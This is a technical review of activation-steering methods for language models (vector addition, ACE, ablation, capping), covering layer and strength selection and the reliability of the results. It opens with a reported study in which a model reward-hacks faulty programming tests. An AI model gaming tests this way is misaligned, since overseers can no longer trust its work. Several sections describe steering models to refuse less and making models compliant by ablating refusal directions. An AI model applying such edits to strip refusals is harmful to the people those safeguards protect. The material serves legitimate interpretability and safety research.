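Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared vector addition with capping, which sets a maximum on the component along a direction. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, and it cheated on 27% of them. Capping the component along a cheating direction cut this to 3% or less, with no significant change in how many ordinary tasks the model solved. Addition did better when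 they trained the vector by gradient descent instead of taking a difference in means, cutting cheating to 0% and raising the share of ordinary tasks solved from 75% to 82%. Written instructions not to cheat were nearly as effective at preventing cheating, cutting it to 2%. These results cover one model and mainly one kind of task.

A threshold depends on the data used to choose it. When Meek and colleagues moved from programming to ordinary language tasks, the activations had a different distribution and they had to choose new thresholds. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured the default assistant of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its average was below the English threshold in all 30 other languages, and further below in languages with less text on the web. A cap meant to leave normal behaviour alone would therefore alter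 it in those 30 languages. ACE's r− is the same kind of reference level, so an offset fitted on English texts could easily be wrong for Swahili ones.

### What each edit needs and guarantees

This table's guarantees about averages and covariances hold for the data used for fitting, and for new inputs only to the extent that they resemble that data.

| Edit | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
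| Vector addition along r | Both class means | Raises every linear score that predicts the label better than a constant, by an unknown amount |
| Directional ablation | Both class means | Component along r is zero, measured from the origin; class means become equal |
| ACE | Both class means | Component along r is at the chosen level for every input; class means become equal |
| LEACE | Labelled examples and the overall mean and covariance | Class means become equal with the least average squared change; the overall mean stays the same |
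| Matching means | Both class means, and the class of each input | Class means become equal with the least change, when only one class may change |
| Matching means and covariances | Means and covariances of both classes, and the class of each input | Class means and covariances both become equal, with the least change to one class |
| LEACE-Switch | The same as LEACE, with two classes that cover all the data | Covariance with the label changes sign, with the least change |
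| MidSteer | Examples of the source and target concepts, and the overall mean and covariance | Covariance with the source label becomes what it was with the target label, with the least change |
| Capping | A direction, and a threshold from typical activations | No component lies beyond the threshold at the edited layer; activations within the range do not change |

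## Choosing the layer, the token positions and the strength

Fitting produces an r and an r− for every layer and token position where the researcher recorded activations. The researcher then has to pick one pair, decide which tokens to edit, and set alpha. Marshall and colleagues chose the layer by looking at the steered results.

### Why one layer can be enough

Marshall and colleagues edit the whole residual stream at every token, just after a single layer near the middle of the model, so that later layers receive only edited activations. Changing only that layer's contribution would leave out what earlier layers had added to the stream, and changing only the newest token would leave the concept's original level in the rest of the prompt, where later layers could still use it.

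Editing at a badly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense, and the best layers were near the middle of the model. *Centered Ablation* (2026) describes the same two failures for directional ablation at the last layer. A plausible explanation is that early layers do not yet represent how formal a text is, so r captures little there and later layers can still compute the formality. Near the end, few layers remain to turn a disturbed activation into coherent text.

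McKenzie and colleagues suggest that an earlier edit also gives the model more opportunity to correct it. They steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80 because self-corrections were easier to interpret there, and they acknowledge that choosing a layer after seeing results can bias the findings. A somewhat later layer might be better for a lasting change of tone.

The middle layer is only a starting point. In eight models, the layers that *COSMIC* selected for ACE were between 38% and 71% of the way through. The choice also depends on the concept. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Siu and colleagues' search selected layer 10 for reducing contradictions of a supplied text, layer 18 for reducing agreement with toxic statements, and layer 24 for reducing invented facts. Layer 24 may have been selected by chance, since the model got only 23 of 200 validation questions right with ACE at that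 layer.

*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo et al., 2026) shows how much the layer matters for vector addition. When Llama-3-8B was steered towards conscientiousness, steering at early layers had almost no effect, steering at layer 15 helped, and steering at some other layers was worse than not steering. On Qwen2.5-3B, moving three edits from layers 21–23 to layers 33–35, the last three in the model, raised the probability of the conscientious answer from 52% to 85%. That test used yes-or-no questions, and such a late edit may be able to change a one-word answer without being able to steer a paragraph.

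### Which tokens to read and edit

The last token of the prompt is not always the best place to read r and r−. For half of the eight models in *COSMIC*, one of the four tokens before the last scored higher with ACE.

Editing every token to the same level is cruder than the way a model follows an instruction. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares activations with and without a written instruction to show a trait. The instruction shifted some tokens much more than others, and at some layers it shifted almost nothing except the first few tokens of the question. These comparisons also give a quick first guess at which layer to edit. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, earlier researchers had chosen to steer at the last layer where the instruction had a large effect of its own, or at the layer after it.

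### COSMIC's selection procedure

*COSMIC* selects a layer and token position without generating any text. The paper applies this method to refusal. For formality, the steps would be as follows.

1. Fit a candidate r and r− at every layer and at each of the last five prompt tokens. A 32-layer model gives 160 candidates.
2. Find the 10% of layers where the average formal and casual activations have the lowest cosine similarity. The later steps compare activations at these layers.
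3. Run 100 validation prompts of each class without an edit, and average the activations at the point where the answer begins.
4. For each candidate, run the casual prompts with an edit towards formality and the formal prompts with an edit away from it. With ACE, these are alpha = 1 and alpha = 0. Average the activations again.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between the edited casual average and the unedited formal average, and between the edited formal average and the unedited casual average. The sum is the candidate's score.
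6. Discard candidates that fail any of three filters, and choose the highest score among the rest.

The filters remove candidates from the last fifth of the layers, candidates that change the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much, and some candidates read at the last token. On Llama-3.1-70B, scores for the other four token positions peaked between layers 25 and 35, but scores for the last token rose again at later layers, producing a false positive. The last token is right next to the answer, so a direction read there can change the recorded activations without changing the behaviour. *COSMIC* therefore discards last-token candidates from layers beyond the typical peak of the other positions.

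With 160 candidates and 200 prompts, the procedure takes up to 32,000 runs of the model, each on a short prompt. It saves work mainly because nobody has to define or judge the behaviour in the output.

Cosine similarity depends on where the origin is, although *COSMIC* describes it as not doing so. This weakness in the score matters for ACE. In the two-number model, the casual average (3, 4) and the formal average (5, 4) have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Adding 100 to the second number of both raises it to 0.9998, although the difference between the averages is the same. An edit that does nothing can therefore get a nearly perfect score when activations lie far from the origin.

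This may have happened with Gemma-2-27B, whose harmful and harmless prompts had unusually similar activations. The procedure selected layer 0 for vector addition and ablation. If layer 0 means the input to the first layer, a template token has the same activation there for every prompt, so r is zero apart from rounding error. Subtracting the overall average before computing cosines should help, and so should requiring each candidate to score better than no edit.

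The procedure also can't be used to check whether an edit is standardized, because it compares averages. An edit that made half the casual prompts too formal and left the other half too casual could still match the formal average.

### Grid search with a KL filter

Siu and colleagues evaluate each setting by the model's actual output. They divide the data for the target behaviour into 40% for fitting, 10% for selection and 50% for the final test.

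1. Fit the edit at every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth.
2. For vector addition, try each whole-number coefficient from −3 to 3. For ACE, use only the equivalent of alpha = 0.
3. Run the edited model on the selection prompts and score its answers.
4. Run it on ordinary instructions as well, and compare its next-token probabilities with those of the unedited model. Discard the setting if the average KL divergence is above 0.1.
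5. Choose the remaining setting with the highest score.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. If the unedited model gives two words a 50% chance each and the edited model gives them 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.1.

With nine candidate layers and 171 selection prompts, the ACE search on refusal requires generating about 1,500 answers of up to 64 tokens each. Trying five values of alpha would require five times as many. Siu and colleagues estimate that a full experiment, including tests on all their other datasets, takes one to three hours on a single GPU.

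Without the filter, steering refusal or hallucination worked better but often more than doubled the unintended changes in other behaviours. The filter can also reject every candidate, as it did for directional ablation of refusal on Gemma-2-2B.

Passing the filter doesn't guarantee good text, because the filter checks only the first token of the answer. It also averages the divergence over prompts, so a setting can pass even if it ruins a few of them. If 95 of 100 prompts are unaffected and the other five have a divergence of 1.5, the average is 0.075, which passes.

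For formality, the filter also has the opposite problem, because it would count intended changes, such as replacing "Hey" with "Good morning", as damage. An edit that stops refusals should leave the answers to ordinary instructions unchanged, but a formality edit is supposed to change them. It makes more sense to run the check on prompts whose answers should be the same in any tone, such as sums or requests for code only.

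*TopoSteer* selects layers without running the edited model, favoring those where the differences between paired examples vary most. Across five models, it took an average of 8.4 minutes for six traits, compared with 15.9 for a method that tests layers on labelled prompts. The slower method produced the intended answer with a probability of 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for *TopoSteer*. It is doubtful that *TopoSteer*'s selector would suit ACE, because widely varying differences also make r noisier.

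### Setting alpha

The natural settings are alpha = 0 and alpha = 1, which correspond to the two class means. Marshall and colleagues found that values slightly outside this range worked better. With ACE applied at layer 15, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate when alpha was either −0.5 or 1.5. They think values outside the range are needed because ACE's standardization is imperfect.

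Part of the improvement may arise because refusal is a yes-or-no behaviour. Suppose the chance that a reply opens with a formal greeting is 1/(1 + e^(−6(alpha − c))), where c is 0.3 for formal prompts and 0.7 for slangy ones. The chances are 77% and 23% at alpha = 0.5, and 99% and 86% at alpha = 1. At alpha = 1.5 both are at least 99%, which hides the remaining difference in how easily the prompts produce the greeting. Agreement at −0.5 and 1.5 is therefore weak evidence about whether alpha = 0.5 would give equal results.

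An alpha of 1.5 sets the component half a class gap beyond the average for formal text. How unusual that is depends on the spread of the formal examples. If their levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 class gaps, about 16% of them are already above 1.5, so the edit stays within the range of the examples. Almost none are above 3. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, even 1.5 is far beyond any of the examples, and the fitted means are no evidence of what the model will do there. A sensible first limit is the range from the 5th percentile of the casual levels to the 95th percentile of the formal ones, measured on examples not used for fitting.

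In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain why more strength is not always better. They analyse vector addition in a simplified model where each concept is a set of words. As the strength increases, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls, and words unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones. This leaves a useful range of strengths in which related words are still becoming more likely and the output has not yet narrowed to a few words. Experiments on eleven language models support the theory.

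The peaks occur at different strengths for different prompts. In the simplified model, a peak at coefficient c under vector addition would occur at alpha = c + a(v) under ACE, where a(v) is the prompt's starting level. If prompts differ only in that level, their peaks would all occur at the same alpha. ACE would not remove differences that come from the perpendicular part of the activation.

### Why a vector addition setting does not carry over

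The coefficient in vector addition sets how far a prompt's level moves, while alpha in ACE sets the level it ends at. If adding r once works well on prompts whose average level is 0.3, it raises that average to 1.3, so the closest ACE setting is alpha = 1.3, not 1. The two edits then match only on average, because addition preserves the differences between the prompts' levels, while ACE sets them all to 1.3.

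The units often differ too. Siu and colleagues scale every direction to length 1, so if r has length 10, their largest coefficient moves an activation by only 0.3 class gaps. Xenos and colleagues set the push as a fraction of the length of each token's activation, so the same setting moves longer activations further. Dividing the length of a fixed push by the length of r at that layer converts it to class gaps.

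The layer also has to be chosen again for each method. For reducing agreement with toxic statements in Llama-3.1-8B, Siu and colleagues' search selected layer 18 for ACE and layer 8 for CAA. Across their experiments, they found that the best layer usually differed between methods.

### A worked selection for formality

The numbers in this example are invented. A company fits ACE at five layers of a 32-layer model. It runs each version on 100 slangy and 100 formal prompts, and a stronger model rates the formality of the replies from 0 to 100. It also measures KL divergence on 100 arithmetic and coding requests at alpha = 0 and alpha = 1, and records the higher value.

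The ratings are listed with slangy prompts first and formal prompts second. The margin is the lower rating at alpha = 1 minus the higher rating at alpha = 0, so it is large only if the edit works on both kinds of prompt.

| Layer | Ratings at alpha = 0 | Ratings at alpha = 1 | Margin | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 38 and 71 (unedited) | 38 and 71 (unedited) | – | 0 |
| 8 | 36 and 69 | 40 and 72 | −29 | 0.01 |
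| 12 | 27 and 38 | 70 and 79 | 32 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 24 and 29 | 77 and 82 | 48 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 22 and 25 | 82 and 84 | 57 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 33 and 60 | 47 and 74 | −13 | 0.05 |

Layer 20 has the largest margin, but the company rejects it because its KL divergence is three times the limit of 0.1. An edit that changes the answers to sums that much is altering more than tone. Layer 16 is the best of the remaining layers. Layer 8 has a low divergence only because the edit there barely changes anything.

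The company then tries higher values of alpha at layer 16.

| Alpha | Slangy prompts | Formal prompts | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 82 | 0.06 |
| 1.25 | 81 | 83 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 84 | 85 | 0.14 |

An alpha of 1.5 gives the most even ratings but fails the filter. Raising alpha from 1 to 1.25 narrows the difference between slangy and formal prompts from 5 points to 2. If ratings have a standard deviation of 15, each of those differences has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The company keeps alpha = 1, reads a sample of full replies for damage that can't be seen in the first token, and measures the final edit on prompts it has not used before.

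## Why adding a vector gives uneven results

A setting that works on average can still fail on many individual prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure systematically how often this happens with vector addition. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, they applied CAA to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

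For each question, they added the difference in means, multiplied by a strength between −1.5 and 1.5, and recorded the same difference in answer scores that Braun uses. They define steerability as the slope of this score difference against the strength. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

Slopes varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half the questions had negative slopes. The slopes usually formed one broad cluster where steering worked well, but often formed two where it worked badly, sometimes with one cluster below zero.

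The answer format explains part of the unevenness. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters and the "Yes" and "No" answers in the fitting data, yet many vectors still worked better when the intended answer took a particular form, such as "Yes". A vector that mainly made the model more likely to answer "Yes" would split the results into two clusters, because it would help on questions where "Yes" was the intended answer and hurt on the rest. The format accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

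They also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors often still worked, and the rank correlation between steerability on the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But steerability was lower on average and fell sharply for several concepts. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people mostly steer a model towards things it would not otherwise do.

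Later studies found similar unevenness. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), the share of test questions that moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and also found substantial variation.

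Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, chose one strength per method and kept it fixed, as a company deploying a model would. On questions about hallucination, CAA raised the share of intended answers from 58% to 84% on Llama 2 7B but left it at 58% on Llama 2 13B. Adding a role description to the prompt cut a related score on the steered 7B model from 0.78 to 0.67. Without steering, the score on ordinary prompts was 0.59. On the three other models compared, adding the role description moved the score by at most 0.05, though two of them had gained little from steering.

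### What predicts reliability

In a thesis, Braun looks for the explanation in the activations used to fit the vector. One predictor is how well the example pairs agree, measured as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference vector and r. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions where the effect went the wrong way.

Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so the more they disagree, the shorter r is relative to them. Individual differences were about twice as long as r for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If the differences for a behaviour have similar lengths, their average cosine with r is roughly the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 for the hardest.

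The other predictor is how well the two classes separate along r. Braun measures this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |m+ − m−| / √((s+² + s−²)/2)

Here m+ and m− are the class averages of the component along r, and s+ and s− are the standard deviations. On ACE's scale the averages are 1 apart, so if both classes have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 2. Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer and had fewer reversals. Across the 36 behaviours, both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect and with the share of reversals.

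Braun also found that less steerable behaviours usually separated cleanly along a trained classifier's direction, even when they overlapped along r. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and with so many dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups it was trained on.

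*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested similar predictors on six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions. It used the same agreement measure and a signal-to-noise ratio that divides |r|² by the total variance of the two classes, tr(S+) + tr(S−). The table gives the correlations with steerability.

| Predictor | Within each model | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
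|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement with r | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The sampling formula for r also implies that a lower signal-to-noise ratio gives a less accurate direction for a given number of examples. In artificial activations with a known true direction, Bhattarai and Alhanai found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the ratio and the accuracy of the fitted direction. Some of the ratio's predictive power may therefore come from sampling error, which more examples would reduce. Sampling error can't be the whole explanation, though, because Braun's vectors were mostly stable at 250 pairs and still had the opposite of the intended effect on many questions.

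Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045. They measured separation as a raw difference, without dividing it by the spread within each class, and they describe it in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. They also measured success by the final trait score, not by how much steering changed it. These choices may explain the conflict, or the predictors may work for multiple-choice answers and fail for the longer answers that Bas and Novak scored.

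All this evidence is correlational. Braun points out that agreement and separation could both depend on whether the model has a coherent linear representation of the behaviour.

### What ACE removes and what it leaves

ACE by design removes variation in how much of the concept an activation already carries along r, which is one cause of uneven results. But this cause probably explains little of what Tan and colleagues measured. If the answer score rose linearly with the level along r, at the same rate for every question, adding r would change every score by the same amount and all the slopes would be equal. Different starting levels can produce different slopes only if the relationship is nonlinear, and a negative slope only if the score also falls over some range, as when an activation already near the best level gets pushed past it. ACE would help in that case. But when an activation starts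 well below the target, ACE pushes it in the same direction as vector addition, so a question whose score moves the wrong way from there should do so with either method.

One remaining cause is a wrong direction, such as an r that partly encodes a topic or the answer "Yes". Another is a concept that needs several directions. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours resist steering because the model treats each one as several separate behaviours. Suppose that in an invented model, casual texts are at (0, 0), half the formal texts are at (2, 0) because of their vocabulary, and the other half are at (0, 2) because of their sentence structure. The formal average is (1, 1), so r is (1, 1). Both methods move a casual text to (1, 1), which is halfway to each kind of formality and may not read as either. ACE has the advantage of leaving a text at (2, 0) where it is, since its level is already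 1, while vector addition moves it to (3, 1).

A curved representation causes problems at intermediate settings. Suppose casual, neutral and formal texts lie on a semicircle at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). ACE at alpha = 0.5 and adding half of r both move a casual text to (0, 0), where no natural text lies.

Braun argues that vector addition fails on hard behaviours because a constant shift is too simple. ACE's shift varies, but only in size, whereas Braun found that the example differences varied mainly in direction. Their relative variation in length was about the same for easy and hard behaviours.

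Finally, later layers can respond differently to the same level in different contexts. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is unavoidable because a model with more concepts than dimensions must let some of their directions overlap. The change that would make a particular text express a concept coherently then mixes contributions from many concepts, and the mixture differs from text to text.

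A shared steering vector therefore deviates from the ideal path for most texts. Gao and colleagues argue that one can estimate the size of this deviation but not whether it will help or hinder, because that depends on an unknown mixture of other concepts. Their experiments on 100 concepts match the predicted geometry. If this argument is right, some unevenness will remain even with a well-fitted r, and ACE cannot remove it because ACE moves every activation along the same line.

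### Equal levels and unequal thresholds

A simple model shows when equal levels are useful. Suppose the prompts' starting levels, in units of r, follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The language model opens its reply with a formal greeting whenever the level after the edit is above 0.8.

Without an edit, about 5% of prompts get the greeting. Adding r once moves the centre of the curve to 1 and puts about 66% of prompts above the threshold. ACE at alpha = 1 puts every prompt at 1, so all of them get the greeting. Raising the coefficient to 1.96 gets vector addition to 99%, but half the prompts are then at least 1.96 class gaps above the casual average, where the output is more likely to degenerate.

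The threshold can vary between prompts, because the rest of the activation makes a formal greeting more or less natural. In the next table, the threshold follows a bell curve around 0.8 and is unrelated to the starting level.

| Standard deviation of the threshold | Greeting after adding r | Greeting after ACE, alpha = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 66% |
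| 1 | 57% | 58% |

ACE's advantage shrinks from 34 percentage points to about 5 when the thresholds vary as much as the starting levels, and almost disappears when they vary twice as much. By then, most of the unevenness comes from the thresholds, which ACE doesn't control.

Adding r can even be more reliable than ACE if the threshold depends on the starting level. Suppose the response of later layers depends on formality relative to the rest of the conversation, so that a prompt starting at level a has a threshold of 0.8 + a. Adding r produces the greeting every time, because a + 1 is always above 0.8 + a. ACE at alpha = 1 produces it only when a is below 0.2, which is true of 66% of prompts. The two methods produce the greeting equally often when the threshold rises by 0.5 for each unit of starting level.

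The relationship may well be reversed for refusal. A harmful request starts high along r, and the rest of its activation probably also makes refusal more likely, so its threshold should be low. Harmful and harmless prompts would then differ in both starting position and threshold. Vector addition would preserve both differences, while ACE would remove the difference in starting position. Refusal may therefore be an unusually favourable test for ACE, and ACE's advantage could be smaller for tone or style.

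### What an experiment should find

To measure these thresholds, one can record each prompt's unedited level, then run ACE at increasing values of alpha and note the lowest value at which the behaviour appears. If that value rises by less than half a unit per unit of unedited level, ACE should give more even results than vector addition. The comparison should use the same average level after the edit for both methods, because otherwise one makes a larger change on average.

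If the division of causes above is right, such an experiment should find that

- ACE's advantage is largest on prompts that differ widely in the concept, such as a mixture of slangy and formal ones. With a fixed threshold of 0.8 and starting levels that have a standard deviation of only 0.1, adding r already works on 98% of prompts.
- Low agreement among the example differences predicts failure for both methods.
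- Low separation along r predicts failure less well for ACE, since ACE removes the spread that makes the classes overlap. This holds only if the spread is not a sign that r encodes something else.
- Most prompts that start well below the target and move the wrong way with vector addition also do so with ACE.

Evenness of the final behaviour is a better measure for comparing ACE with vector addition than the share of prompts that move the wrong way. The latter unfairly penalises ACE, which by design lowers any prompt that starts above alpha. Testing agreement and separation individually would also help settle whether Braun's findings extend to ACE.

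Vector addition should do about as well as ACE when prompts start at similar levels or when thresholds vary much more than levels do. It may do better when there are too few examples to measure the level accurately, or when r− comes from prompts in the wrong format.

Adding a vector is also the better choice when the differences between inputs should be kept. Suppose a magazine wants its automatic summaries of film reviews to sound slightly warmer. A summary of a scathing review starts at level 0.2 and a summary of a glowing one at 0.9. Adding 0.3 times r moves them to 0.5 and 1.2, so readers can still tell from the tone which film the critic liked. ACE at alpha = 0.85 gives the same average warmth but puts both summaries at 0.85, which makes the scathing one much warmer and the glowing one slightly cooler than before.

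## Measured comparisons with vector addition

Three studies ran ACE and vector addition on the same models. Two tested only refusal, and ACE's clearest lead in the third was also on refusal. The studies vary a good deal in how fairly they compare the two methods.

### Refusal curves on ten models

Marshall and colleagues tested ACE on ten open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B and models from the Qwen, Yi and Gemma families. They gave the models harmful requests and everyday instructions at a range of steering strengths. They used Llama 3 70B Instruct to classify each reply as a refusal or not, guided by five labelled examples. One example is a model's reply that it has no favourite food because it can't eat, which is labelled as not a refusal.

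Plotting the share of refusals against alpha gives one curve for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts. With vector addition, the two curves should be about one unit apart. The test prompts come from the same two sources as the fitting examples, so harmless prompts start near level 0 and harmful ones near level 1. If refusal depended only on the level, harmless prompts would need an alpha about one unit higher to reach the same share of refusals. ACE removes this difference in starting level, so any remaining gap must have another cause.

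On Llama 3 8B Instruct, ACE brought the curves much closer together than vector addition did. With ACE, the curves nearly meet at alpha = −0.5 and alpha = 1.5, but some gap remains at 0 and 1. Both methods seem to have used the same r, so of the three studies, this one comes closest to testing the edit itself.

ACE also standardized refusal better than vector addition on the other models, but on some of them no method fully controlled refusal. The paper shows these results only as graphs, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. First-generation Qwen models may have been among the difficult cases, since *COSMIC* excluded them from its tests partly because of "pathological refusal behavior" in the earlier ACE results.

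The paper also prints sample replies with ACE's alpha and vector addition's coefficient each set to 0 and 1. The comparison at 0 makes vector addition look worse than it is, because a coefficient of 0 leaves the model unedited. The fair counterpart to ACE at alpha = 0 is a negative coefficient. At 1, both methods made the model refuse both prompts.

The hand-picked layers are another weakness. Picking a layer because ACE works well there may unintentionally favour ACE, and the text doesn't specify whether layers were also picked to suit vector addition. *COSMIC*'s automatic search later chose a layer for ACE in Llama 3 8B three layers earlier than the hand-picked one. The text also gives no number of test prompts or margins of error.

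One of the ten models, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, is a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. Directional ablation made it output a jumble of digits and word fragments, while ACE at alpha = 0 produced coherent text. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. A large component of r− along r would produce this difference.

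This result is a printed example from one model, and it isn't evidence against vector addition, which doesn't depend on a zero point. The offset may not be the only cause of the result. Arditi and colleagues' version of ablation edits every layer, so if the replication did the same, the two edits also differed in how many layers they changed.

The offset's contribution is also narrower than the example suggests. Ablation followed by adding beta times r gives exactly the same result as ACE with

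alpha = beta − r·r−/|r|²

Someone who edited the same layer and tried enough values of beta would therefore find the coherent setting without knowing r−. The offset makes that search unnecessary because it gives the level of ordinary text in advance.

### Inducing refusal at a single setting

*COSMIC* compares ACE at alpha = 1 with adding r once, on 512 harmless prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused without the system prompt that interfered with the examples in the earlier experiment.

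| Model | Vector addition | ACE, alpha = 1 | ACE's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% | 30% | −40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 98% | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 63% | −6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 95% | 16 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2% | 76% | 74 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 98% | −2 |

ACE averages 77% and vector addition 70%, but ACE leads only because of Gemma-2-27B. Without that model, vector addition leads 84% to 77%. On Gemma-2-27B, the search picked layer 0 for addition, where r is probably close to zero, so the 74-point gap on that model most likely comes from a failed search rather than a weakness of addition.

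The two methods should do about equally well here. All the test prompts are harmless, so they start near level 0, and adding r once moves their average to about 1, which is also where ACE puts it. ACE's only possible advantage is that it removes the spread among harmless prompts. The experiment uses a fair steering strength, but it doesn't test whether harmful and harmless prompts end up behaving alike.

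*COSMIC* chose the layer and token separately for each method, and the chosen layers were 1 to 21 apart, so most of the differences in results may come from the directions. Gemma-2-9B was the only model on which both methods used the same token position and neighbouring layers, and there the results differ by 2 points.

The figures for addition on Llama-3.1-70B also contain an unexplained inconsistency. *COSMIC* reports a rate of 46% for the run in which only the validation examples had the system prompt, and gives the ordinary rate as a change from that run, which works out to 70%. Both runs used the same training examples and are listed with the same layer and token, so the vector should be identical. Addition is ahead of ACE at either rate, but the 24-point difference is larger than the gap between the methods on four of the six models.

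*COSMIC* concludes that no single steering method works best everywhere, and suggests that some models may represent refusal linearly and others affinely. The first claim fits the table, but these data are not enough to support the second because the methods used different directions. Vector addition also can't distinguish the two kinds of representation, since moving the zero point doesn't change what it does.

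The refusal count relies on matching set phrases, a method the same paper criticizes as unreliable because an opening such as "I" can begin either a refusal or a helpful answer.

### Higher alpha on models that seldom refuse

*COSMIC* tested five models that seldom refuse. At alpha = 1, compliance with harmful requests fell by 10–20%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Raising alpha to 2 and 3 did not steadily strengthen refusal in any of the five. One model became safer at 1 but returned to roughly its original behaviour at 2. Gemma-2-9B was less safe at 2 and 3 than without steering, and it also refused fewer harmless prompts at those settings.

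*COSMIC* suggests that either refusal is not well described by a linear or affine function, or the difference in means does not capture the structure that matters. Both explanations assume that a linear or affine representation would make behaviour change steadily with alpha, but it need not when alpha is far outside the range of the examples. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, for example, concepts have directions, but the output doesn't change steadily with steering strength.

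The choice of models also makes the results harder to interpret. Two of the five were community versions fine-tuned to comply with everything, but the researchers made the other three compliant by applying ACE at alpha = 0. After that edit, harmful and harmless examples have the same average component along the original r at the edited layer, so a new difference in means fitted there can contain only what the first edit left behind. Erratic steering with that remainder is weak evidence about how refusal works in an unedited model.

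### Effects and side effects in SteeringSafety

Siu and colleagues' benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers five steering methods and 18 datasets. The main models are Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers steered each model to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured how well the steering worked and how the model's other behaviours changed. They did not test steering towards more refusal, so a high refusal score here means a method suppressed refusals.

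They call the intended change effectiveness and the unintended change entanglement. With scores between 0 and 1, the formulas are

effectiveness = average of (steered − original) / (1 − original)

entanglement = √(average of (steered − original)²)

The first average covers the datasets for the target behaviour, and the second covers all the others. If steering raises a target score from 0.80 to 0.85, it closes a quarter of the distance to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 0.25. If three other scores change by 0.03, 0 and −0.06, entanglement is about 0.039. The ratio of effectiveness to entanglement is then about 6.5.

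The table gives this ratio for each method. The last column shows the better result from two other methods, PCA and LAT, which each add a vector. PCA finds its vector from the direction in which activations vary most, and LAT from the direction in which differences between pairs of activations vary most.

| Target and model | ACE | CAA | Ablation | Better of PCA and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Gemma | 5.96 | 0.00 | – | −0.25 |
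| Refusal, Llama | 7.91 | 0.90 | 6.70 | 0.54 |
| Refusal, Qwen | 9.68 | 0.17 | 4.62 | 0.31 |
| Hallucination, Gemma | −0.96 | 0.04 | −0.66 | −0.31 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 1.76 |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Bias, Gemma | 2.00 | −0.41 | 5.22 | 7.05 |
| Bias, Llama | 4.19 | 4.26 | 5.61 | 2.13 |
| Bias, Qwen | 2.15 | −0.05 | 6.88 | 8.37 |

ACE did far better than CAA on refusal in all three models, and two smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern. On the other two targets, ACE was ahead in three of six cases. CAA did better at reducing hallucination in Llama, where it and PCA raised accuracy on one set of factual questions by roughly half. Accuracy started low, though, and in the smaller validation set used to choose settings, Llama with CAA still answered only about one question in nine correctly.

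The ratio is least informative when effects are small. Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 bias questions correctly, and steering raises this to 860. Effectiveness is 0.01/0.15, or 0.067. If the other scores change by only 0.01, the ratio is 6.7, which is higher than ACE's ratio for refusal in Gemma, even though only ten more answers are correct. This matters for the bias rows, where no method closed as much as 20% of the distance to a perfect score.

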